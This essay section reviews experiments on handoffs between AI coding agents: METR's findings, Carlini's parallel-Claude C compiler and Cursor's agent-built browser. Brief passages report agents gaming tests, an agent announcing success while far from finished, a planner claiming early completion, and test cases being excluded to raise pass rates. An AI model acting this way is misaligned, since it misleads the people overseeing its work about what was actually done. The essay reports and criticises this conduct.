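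METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

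Samuel Albanie, in an online comment on the 2025 paper, was more hopeful about agents. He put the value of familiarity at roughly a factor of ten and attributed most of it to the time maintainers had already spent learning the project. Models can read much faster than people, but developers don't give them what a new employee gets to see: chat threads, emails, plans and priorities, conversation transcripts, and histories of earlier work on the same machine. Albanie calls this unused material a "context overhang". Much of it is in formats made for people, and giving agents access to it creates security problems. He expects companies to solve both problems because doing so will be profitable, and he thinks agents will then get at least most of the benefit that staff get from settling in.

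This is the argument for documentation applied to METR's figures. The list of missing material is convincing, and Lopopolo's team at OpenAI moved its decisions into the repository for the same reason. The claim that having the material would help is less convincing, because Naur's group B had the relevant pages and didn't recognise that they applied.

### Patches that pass the tests and still fail review

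A newcomer's change can work and still be unwelcome to the code's maintainers. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens with AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent passes if its patch satisfies automatic tests.

Four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had once accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not properly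 solve the problem.

Notes could prevent some of these refusals, since a project can write its standards into an instruction file. METR thinks better prompting would remove many of the problems. It also points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Patches that break distant code are harder to prevent with a list of rules, because avoiding them requires knowing how the parts of the program depend on each other.

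Most experiments on handoffs between coding agents count a task as solved when the tests pass, so they can miss the structural decay that Naur described.

### What notes save an agent that takes over

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much effort a new agent spends on rediscovering what its predecessor had already found out. They let an agent running Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, start on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that should take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. They interrupted its work at up to three points in each task:

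- after its first change to the program's source code (75 cases);
- after the first test result that followed (75 cases);
- after its first change in response to a failed test (31 cases).

This gave 181 interrupted tasks. For each one, a successor received the original task and the files as the predecessor had left them, either alone or with the full log of the predecessor's work, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The structured note had fixed headings for details such as changed files, the latest test result, remaining uncertainties and next steps. Three models each served as successor, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table gives the median number of steps, counting each action and each result as one step, and the share of tasks solved.

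| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 steps, 46% | 41 steps, 53% | 53 steps, 51% | 55 steps, 51% |
| Gemma | 49 steps, 43% | 21 steps, 49% | 33 steps, 44% | 39 steps, 44% |
| Devstral | 175 steps, 34% | 73 steps, 49% | 123 steps, 44% | 125 steps, 45% |

The log cut the number of steps by 57% to 59%. The notes cut it by 20% to 46%, or about a third to four fifths as much. The successor's first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters with the log, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note. Over the whole run, both the log and the notes cut the total text processed by 42% to 63%, because the successor needed to explore less. These figures exclude the work of writing the notes.

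Half-finished code alone seems to have saved the successors very few steps. When the same three models started the 75 tasks from scratch, their median runs lasted 107, 49 and 167 steps, almost the same as for successors that received only the files. The comparison is rough because the medians cover different sets of runs. But the result makes sense, because an agent fixing a bug spends much of its effort finding the fault, and the files show only the few lines it then changed.

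Good notes made these agents much more efficient but did less to raise the share of tasks they solved. The full log raised that share by 6 to 15 percentage points, which was statistically significant for all three models. Notes raised it by a significant 9 to 11 points for Devstral, but the gains for Qwen and Gemma were 1 to 5 points and could be due to chance. In 61 of the 181 cases, the predecessor had already solved the task before the interruption, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. Among the 110 unfinished tasks with no new damage, successors with only the files solved 14% to 24%, and the best form of handoff raised this to between 24% and 28%.

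Successors who received only the files needed the most steps when the predecessor had just responded to a failed test. By then the predecessor has tried an idea, seen it fail and changed the code again. Qwen's median at this stage was 122 steps, compared with 101 after a first change and 93 after a first test result. The files contain the latest version, but they don't show which test failed, what the error was or why the predecessor made the last change. A successor can't tell whether that change was a considered repair or a guess, so it has to rerun the tests and work out the reasons. Devstral solved 39% of these tasks with the full log, compared with 19% without it.

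Part of the extra effort may reflect harder tasks, because a task reaches this point only if the predecessor has failed at something. Still, the result is directly relevant to research, where most attempts fail and the final code may contain no record of them.

KC and Budathoki also found that some notes told the general story but left out the exact test command or a warning that mattered for the next change. Some successors trusted their predecessor's interpretation and continued along an unproductive path. Successors given full logs sometimes wasted effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence. No format was always best. Qwen solved one bug only with the log and another only with the structured note.

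Each of these tasks involved a single handoff. Repeated handoffs lose more, as they did in Liu's chains, and a large software project may go through thousands of sessions.

### When a compact handoff matches the full history

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found that the value of a predecessor's history depends on which model produced it. They switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at seven points. The receiving model always got the changed files. The table shows the percentage solved among tasks where a switch took place.

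| Takeover | Full history | Summary by outgoing model | No history | Receiver working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 from the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol from the weaker Luna | 67.5 | 68.8 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 from the stronger Opus 4.7 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna from the stronger Sol | 81.0 | 79.8 | 75.4 | 63.6 |

Models given a summary scored within three points of those given the full history in every case. But a stronger model did better without its weaker predecessor's history, and better still when it inherited none of the work. With the Claude models, discarding the first attempt and starting over cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, while continuing from the full history cost $1.61. A weaker model, however, benefited from both a stronger model's reasoning and its code.

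These results are compatible with KC and Budathoki's. History saved steps here too, with GPT-5.6 Sol's takeovers averaging 17 total steps with it and 25 without it. The saving is less useful if the history also steers the successor towards its predecessor's mistakes. A newer model taking over a long project might do well to re-examine its predecessors' conclusions before building on them.

Another danger is that a model receives only the most recent part of a long history. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared recent transcripts with structured notes of the same length, using 1,039 tasks and six receiving models. In 300 of the tasks, another agent had taken ten steps towards resolving a software issue, and the receiver had to identify the relevant lines of code. Scores could range from 0 to 1, and receivers lost points for missing relevant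 lines or including irrelevant ones. All six models scored higher with the structured notes (0.19 to 0.26) than with the recent transcripts (0.03 to 0.15). The notes preserved 93% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, while the transcripts preserved 13%.

The other 739 tasks were invented cases of unfinished work, such as a customer's order with one change already made. Here the researchers also tried the full history, and all six models did better with it than with the structured note. The share of tasks in which they met every requirement was 2 to 11 percentage points higher. GPT-5.4's results show the whole range:

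| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| Statement of the correct current state | 85.3% |

The last row is partly an artefact, because many of the tasks asked for a report on that state. Still, GPT-5.4 failed at least one requirement in 42% of the tasks when given the entire record. An agent that has everything may therefore still fail to work out what matters, and a text that correctly states what matters can be more useful than the record. Liu's designer's notes had the same advantage, because their writer already knew the answer.

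Receivers can also disregard a note. In one order task, two of the six models updated an address despite a note that another agent had already done so. These were the only two repetitions in 114 comparable runs. Repeating an address update takes almost no computing time, but a research agent that repeated a week-long training run would waste a great deal of it.

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied when a strong, expensive model can safely hand the rest of a task to a cheap one. The receiving model either had the full history in its context window or started with only the task and the location of a log file it could search. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, Kimi K3 handed over to the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. When the switch came 30% of the way through Kimi's usual run, Qwen completed 69.9% of the tasks with the full history and 56.6% with the log file. When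 it came at 75%, Qwen completed 76.1% with either. Results for other pairs of models were less regular. When a strong model took over from a weak one, it usually did at least as well with the log file as with the full history, which is consistent with Ganz and colleagues' results.

To find out what makes the timing right, the researchers examined tasks in which Qwen failed after an early switch but succeeded after a slightly later one. Three conditions tended to hold by the later point:

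1. A substantial piece of work existed, such as a program that ran.
2. Somebody had tested or inspected it and learned something, even if the test had failed.
3. The remaining work was narrow, such as repairing one known fault.

In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol had to analyse measurements whose scale was unclear. Qwen failed when it took over before Sol had worked out the conversion, but succeeded when it took over afterwards.

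The team trained a small model to recognise these conditions and trigger the switch. Across 11 pairs of models and two sets of tasks, this cut the average cost by 65.9%, although the team counted Qwen as free because users can run it on their own machines. When Kimi started the work and Qwen finished it, the pair solved 72.6% of the DeepSWE tasks for $1.28 each. Kimi alone solved 73.5% for $4.73, and Qwen alone solved 29.2%. Other pairs lost more. GPT-5.6 Sol's score, for example, fell from 68.1% to 60.2% when Qwen finished its work. The strong models did poorly at choosing when to switch themselves. When the researchers asked them to hand over once the conditions held, Kimi never did, while Sol did on every task and saved much less money.

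A project that meets the conditions has resolved its main uncertainty, and a fresh instance can take over with little more than the files and a short note. But a research project may spend most of its life at an earlier stage, when nobody knows which approach will work. The evidence from both DeepSWE and Liu's worlds suggests that a handoff at that stage loses much more.

### What memory is worth to an agent that keeps it

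Familiarity made METR's maintainers much faster than outsiders. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether agents benefit from it in the same way. They built six series of related tasks, each with something to learn that would help later, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of a poker opponent. Each system went through a series once with its memory intact and once with a reset before every task. The measure of learning was

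gain = (score with memory − score with resets) / (maximum score − score with resets).

If a system scores 40 out of 100 with resets and 55 with memory, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the context window, had an average gain of 25.4% across the six series. When the same model kept a notepad instead, the gain was 18.2%. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its whole history and 7.8% with a notepad, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad. More elaborate memory systems did not beat the plain history overall.

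The series closest to METR's comparison had 19 bug fixes, nine in one open-source project followed by ten in another. Each fix earned up to one point, with higher scores for taking fewer steps. Of the 12 systems, eight did better with memory and four did worse. GPT-5.4 improved the most, from 8.1 to 11.1 points, using software that stores and retrieves memories automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored more than a point lower with either its full history or a notepad. The other two declines are less certain because one comes from a single run and the other is within the margin of error.

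Agents learned most clearly in two series, one on forecasting a furniture retailer's sales and one on tracking which radio channels were in use. In the sales series, agents could keep data and forecasting programs from earlier rounds, and Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, achieved a gain of 65%. Remembering plain facts helped too. In another series, agents answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with quirks such as listing some prices in cents and others in dollars. Claude Code raised its score from 8.2 to 22.1 out of 40, a gain of 44%. Hardly any system learned from a series of medical studies that required combining evidence from several biased samples, although experts had judged that task learnable. Agents also tended to overreact to the latest result. In the sales series, one agent decided its last New York forecast had been too high and predicted flat sales of a bed there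 for five years. In the next round, it decided the new forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year.

The versions with resets received no notes, so the experiment doesn't test documentation directly. It does suggest that these models, which date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, lost only a modest amount of learning when restarted. This makes it easier for fresh instances to match a continuous agent, but a human researcher who has learned far more from two years on a project is harder to match. Agents would also lose more by restarting if they became better at learning from their own experience.

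## A compiler written in 2,000 separate sessions

Most of the coding experiments so far involved a single handoff, but a project at Anthropic went through nearly 2,000 sessions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel with no agent in charge, wrote a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks.

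### How the sessions worked

Carlini wrote a short program that ran Claude Code in an endless loop, starting a new session each time the last one ended. He ran 16 of these loops in parallel. In the standing prompt, he described what to build and asked the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect.

1. The agent started in a fresh container, which is an isolated software environment, and copied the shared code repository into it.
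2. It found its bearings from README files (introductory documents) and progress files, which Carlini had told the agents to update often.
3. It claimed a task by adding a small text file, called a lock, to a folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to pick something else.
4. It did the work, merged in what other agents had changed in the meantime, uploaded the result and removed the lock.
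5. The session ended, and the loop started another in a fresh container.

Carlini set up no other means of communication between the agents. An agent usually took what he calls the "next most obvious" problem. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a running document of failed approaches and remaining tasks. The agents' changes frequently conflicted, but they merged them without help. Carlini also gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, because the agents often rewrote existing functions, while others worked on speed, overall design or documentation.

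### What the compiler could and couldn't do

The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. Even if all 16 loops ran day and night, the average session lasted less than three hours. The sessions produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code.

The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini had given earlier models the same project. One of them, Opus 4.5, wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, so the result depended on the model's ability as well as on how he organised the work.

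Carlini is frank about the shortcomings:

- On x86, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. The agents' version came to over 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32, so the compiler hands this part to GCC, a long-established open-source compiler.
- The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's instead.
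- The compiled programs are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off.
- The Rust code is reasonable, but nowhere near what an expert would write.

Towards the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the shortcomings but only partly succeeded, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Memory loss between sessions may have contributed to the breakages, but nobody ran the same project with an agent that kept its memory.

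### Knowledge stored in tests

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. A compiler test is usually a small program and its expected output, so it records project knowledge in a form that a computer can check. Naur's group B overlooked pages that applied to its problem, but a test that covers the broken behaviour fails whether or not the programmer thought of it.

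The tests also served as a to-do list. While many were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. This stopped working with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it is one huge task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini worked around this by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had built. If it failed, an agent could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. Halving the number of files in question each time would find one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten builds. Because the agents tested different files,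 they found different bugs. Some faults appeared only with two particular files together, and finding those required a further search for pairs.

Notes could not have replaced GCC here, because nobody could have written down in advance how every file should behave. Agents rely heavily on a working program to compare against when they have one. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a test Meta released in May 2026, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its user documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The documentation covers only part of the program's behaviour, and four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions experimenting with the copy.

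Tests are a limited store of knowledge because they protect only what somebody thought to test. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found design choices that suggested the agents had aimed to pass the tests rather than find general solutions, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in the tests. The public list of bugs seemed to him to confirm this.

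### A familiar subject

The agents also started with a great deal of knowledge. According to Lattner, the first major change to the repository set out the basic architecture of the whole compiler. That architecture follows the design taught in university courses and uses names that any LLVM developer would recognise. The agents had no internet access, but he says GCC and LLVM are clearly in Claude's training data and that the model in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He saw nothing novel in the result, and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

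This makes the compiler an unusually easy case for fresh sessions. An instance that opens a file containing a standard stage of a standard design already knows what the stage does and how it connects to the stages around it, so the notes need to cover only what is specific to this compiler. Notes for an original design would have to cover much more. Lattner also praises the design documents that the agents wrote for each major part, and thinks good documentation makes a system much easier for AI to extend. But Carlini didn't try the project without notes, so it is unclear how much they contributed to its success.

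### The person who stayed

Carlini chose the goal and some design features, and collected test suites. He watched for mistakes the agents kept making and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents began to break old features, he set up automatic checks on every change and enforced them more strictly.

Carlini also had to adapt the environment to fresh sessions. The tests printed a few lines at most and wrote the details to a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that an agent could find both with one search. Claude has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

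InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collected reactions to the project. One critic objected that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and work out what to do when all 16 agents got stuck. The objection is fair, because Carlini could see that 16 agents were fixing the same bug, which no single agent could notice, and he had watched earlier models attempt the same compiler. Like the OpenAI product that Lopopolo described, the compiler relied on a long-serving human, even if he left the programming to the agents.

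### A cheaper compiler, and one that changed hands

Later in 2026, Huang, Liang and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University built a C compiler from about a thousand short sessions, for a tiny fraction of the price of Carlini's. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026) describes their system, EvoX Genesis. Its agents formed a hierarchy, unlike Carlini's. Manager agents divided the work by folder, wrote down in each folder what its code must provide to the rest of the program, and reviewed and tested every change before accepting it.

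| | Carlini | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Sessions | Nearly 2,000 | 1,019 |
| Time | Two weeks | About five days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | $44 |
| Lines of Rust | About 100,000 | About 220,000 |
| Processor families | Three | One (x86) |
| Linux kernel | Builds | Not reported |

The second compiler did less, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but a 450-fold difference would pay for a lot of extra work. Huang and colleagues also checked whether repairs lasted. An early version of the compiler correctly handled 61 of a fixed set of 100 randomly generated programs, and a later version handled 93. The other seven took too long even with Clang, an established compiler. After a further revision, all 93 still worked. This result is encouraging after Carlini's trouble with breakages, although it covers only one revision.

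In another trial, the model GLM 5.2 built a separate compiler over 504 sessions. New instances of DeepSeek V4 Flash then took over the repository and continued to develop it without any of the earlier conversations. The project survived the replacement of all its contributors, much as the rescued open-source projects did, although none of its new contributors stayed.

The same trial shows that somebody has to oversee the tests. At the start the compiler failed 275 of 1,870 test cases, and 190 of those failures came from a fault in how the test program compared outputs. By the end DeepSeek's version passed every remaining case, but the project had reduced the set to 1,820 by excluding some cases for documented reasons, including unsupported features. It takes judgement to tell whether a change corrects a faulty test or drops an inconvenient one, since both raise the pass rate.

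As with Carlini's compiler, humans supplied the goals, the outside test suites and the limits, and decided when to start each new phase. Each trial ran only once. Huang and colleagues plan to compare fresh sessions with persistent ones, and to vary a program's notes while keeping its code fixed. Those experiments would show what the notes contribute.

### What happens to code that agents keep extending

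Carlini's agents had one fixed goal from the start, which was to build a C compiler. Most software grows in directions nobody foresaw. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under those conditions with 36 problems divided into 196 stages. Each stage is a new session that inherits only the files, and the agent must extend its earlier program to meet a new requirement without ever seeing the tests.

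In one problem, the agent must write a program that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. If the agent writes rules for Python throughout its first version instead of keeping the language-specific parts separate, it will have to rewrite much of that version later.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is harsh because an early mistake also counts against later stages. Counting only the tests for the main features required at each stage, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 67% of them.

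To measure the decay of structure, Orlanski and colleagues gave every function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(number of lines)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each decision point in the code. *Erosion* is the share of a program's total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 16 lines with complexity 12 (mass 48) and four functions of 9 lines with complexity 4 (mass 12 each). Its erosion is 48/96, or 50%. If an agent adds a feature to the big function and it grows to 36 lines and complexity 20, erosion rises to 120/168, or 71%. If the agent instead writes two more functions like the small ones, erosion falls to 40%.

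Agents mostly squeezed new code into existing functions. In one run, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects written mainly by people, where it rose over time in 53% of cases. The agents' code was also 2.3 times as wordy or repetitive. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last.

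An instruction to avoid specific bad habits made the code much cleaner from the beginning, but in most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate. The instruction did not improve correctness, and GPT-5.5's share of fully correct stages fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. General style advice, which fits easily into an instruction file, therefore seems to do little to slow this decay.

A blog post, *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026), argues that the agent patches its code rather than reorganising it because it inherits the code without any memory of why it made its choices, and so can't tell a deliberate structure from an accidental one. This explanation fits Naur's account, and if it is right, better notes might help. But SlopCodeBench has no runs in which the agent kept its memory, and such an agent might patch just as much. The standard prompt also didn't ask the agents to leave notes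 for later stages.

Newer models do better but still accumulate defects. *Dex Horthy*, a September 2026 interview from the Agentic AI Foundation, gives results for six of the problems, with 30 stages. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed every test at ten stages, but the code of all the models became more defective as the problems went on. Horthy also says that his company HumanLayer, which sells tools for working with coding agents, let lightly supervised agents develop a product for three or four months and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether they would recover. They didn't, and HumanLayer abandoned the 30,000 to 40,000 lines they had written. Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate the patterns they find in a repository, so one poor decision becomes a precedent for the next session. If he is right, agents pick up bad habits from a repository as reliably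 as they pick up knowledge.

Agents also still rewrite existing functions, a problem Carlini assigned a dedicated agent to handle. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reports that on new benchmarks agents write better code than before but rebuild functions already available in a library in 73% to 100% of their solutions.

### Work without a reference answer

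Without the test suites, GCC and the textbooks, the instances would have to rely much more on their notes. Some AI research would keep part of this support. A team trying to make training faster can measure the speed, and a team reproducing a published result knows what number to expect. But Lattner's remark about inventing new designs, "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist," also applies to experiments with surprising results, because no reference program can show whether such a result is a discovery or a bug.

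Agents already struggle when they have to find out what people want. In SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company, 26 simulated colleagues each hold some of the requirements, which sometimes conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests for the required changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments (Faisal 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Neither result shows how much of the shortfall comes from missing project context, but both concern work for which nobody has prepared a complete set of tests.

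*Jasper rough cut* (Lavena, 2026) describes how Luis Lavena is building a compiler for his own language, Jasper, with help from AI agents. He spends about two hours a day on the project, which took in 459 changes in September at a cost of $1,398. Jasper borrows from an existing language, Crystal, but Lavena no longer aims to match it, so he can't use Crystal's compiler to settle how Jasper should behave and has to decide himself. In Crystal, for example, a programmer must read the body of a function to learn whether it stores a piece of code for later use. Lavena wanted the function's first line to show this, and nobody could have written a test for it until he had made that decision.

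## A web browser written by hundreds of agents, and the cost of coordination

Parallel instances can make up for lost experience only if each extra instance adds useful work. Carlini ran 16 agents on his compiler. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, put hundreds on a single web browser project. Its engineer Wilson Lin wanted to know whether spending ten times as much on computing would get ten times as much done.

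### How Cursor organised its agents

Lin first asked a single agent to plan a browser engine, then kept telling it to continue. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of its work and often announced success when it was far from finished, so he moved on to teams. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the first three designs.

In the first, all the agents had equal status. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could claim the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when locking worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's agents also used locks,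 but each lock covered only one task.

Lin then dropped the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, and a write failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents still had nobody in charge. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

The third design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and each worker carried out one task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. This design scaled to hundreds of agents. Lin considers the fresh starts a benefit because agents that run for a long time drift from the goal or develop tunnel vision.

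Lin's follow-up report, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains why he replaced this design too. Every cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, and a plan made in advance couldn't account for what the workers discovered. He next put one agent in charge of both planning and supervision, but it had too many duties. It stopped launching workers, did the work itself and claimed too early that it had finished.

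In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can pass parts to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker has its own copy of the code and no information about the larger system. When it finishes, it writes one handoff note to the planner that set the task, covering what it did, what it found and any concerns. Lin also removed an agent that had checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to send their work through it.

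These workers are close to the short-lived instances described in the argument for documentation. The planners differ because they keep receiving notes after handing out tasks, and so build up knowledge of the project during a run.

### What the browser could do

The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Lin told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, with some 300 on each large machine. Nobody could steer a run once it had started. A screenshot in Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, shows one machine's team after 46 hours, with nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. The team had sent 12.9 billion tokens to the model, or about 56 million per finished task, though much of this was probably the same text resent at every step.

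The browser, FastRender, displayed pages from Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub well enough to use, but rather slowly. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive pages, because an agent had switched that part off while it was unfinished. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that he built the browser from its source code and that its pages were legible and looked mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign beside Google's search button.

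Two days after Cursor's announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes pointed out that the published code didn't compile. For *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the programmer checked the last 100 commits (saved changes) and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had fixed this by the time Willison tried the browser.

Lin's follow-up suggests why the code was broken. When he required every commit to be perfect, one small error could halt the whole system because many agents tried to fix it at once and interfered with one another's changes. He therefore allowed a small, steady rate of errors, which sped up the work but left the code unfinished when the agents stopped. He recommends a clean-up pass before release.

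Critics also disputed that the agents had written the browser from scratch, since it included existing code for page layout and JavaScript. Lin blamed his instructions, which didn't specify what the agents had to write themselves. He recalled that one agent had imported a JavaScript engine rather than wait for the others to finish writing the browser's own.

The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes Oliver Medhurst, a former engineer at the browser maker Mozilla. He was impressed that the agents could manage so much code at all, even poorly, but called the result "incredibly bloated". Two other open-source browsers, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each.

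A smaller project supports his complaint. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a basic browser in 20,000 lines without outside code packages. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines by then, 80 times as many. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because a skilled engineer guided the single agent throughout and FastRender attempted more. Still, the number of agents and the amount of code are weak measures of how much useful work a team did. When Lin writes that the final design scales linearly, he means that more agents produce proportionally more text.

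A browser is also a favourable test case because public standards describe in detail how one should behave, and Lin put them in the repository for the agents to consult. The agents could also compare screenshots of their pages with a correct image. Even so, the first simple version had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, and Lin had to change the instructions for later runs.

### Three ways to calculate the cost

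Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it, and a larger team has more people to keep informed. Among *n* workers there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs, which makes 190 pairs for 20 workers. For the roughly ten thousand agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, it makes about 50 million.

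This formula counts the pairs of agents that could communicate, not the messages they send, as Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) note in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. A team of 19 workers who report only to one coordinator needs 19 links instead of 190. Wu and colleagues also ran teams of 1 to 32 agents on web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Their measure leaves out how much each team achieved, so it doesn't show that eight is the best size.

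Cursor's equal agents coordinated through a file, so the number of pairs doesn't explain why they were slow. They lost time because only one of them could change the file at once. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to predict how much extra processors will help, fits this case better. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, then *N* workers speed it up by a factor of

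*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

With *p* = 95%, twenty workers are about ten times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast as one. If Lin's twenty agents did the work of two, 47% of their work was in effect sequential. If they did the work of three, 30% was. Without a change of design, an unlimited number of agents would have done the work of only 2.1 agents in the first case and 3.4 in the second.

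The sequential share can be reduced, however. Lin did so by removing the lock and the merging agent. In a later run, agents divided the program into many self-contained packages, so they spent far less time waiting for it to compile, and throughput rose to several times its previous level.

Models of research often use a simpler rule, in which output grows as *N* to the power λ (lambda). At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and at lower values each added researcher contributes less than the one before. If twenty agents do the work of two or three, λ is about 0.23 to 0.37, since 20^0.23 ≈ 2 and 20^0.37 ≈ 3. At those values, ten times as many agents would produce only 1.7 to 2.3 times as much. In an online debate about AI forecasts, one participant said 0.4 was about the lowest value they had heard of, and another thought the most likely value was around 0.55.

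Lin's figure illustrates the rule but can't serve as an estimate of λ for AI research. It is one engineer's impression of one bad design, and in his follow-up he estimates that the same twenty agents produced as much as one to three agents would, which would allow a λ of zero.

The three calculations also give very different pictures of large teams:

| Workers | Possible pairs | Speed-up if 95% of the work is parallel | Output at λ = 0.4 |
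|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 190 | 10.3 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 19.8 | 20.9 |

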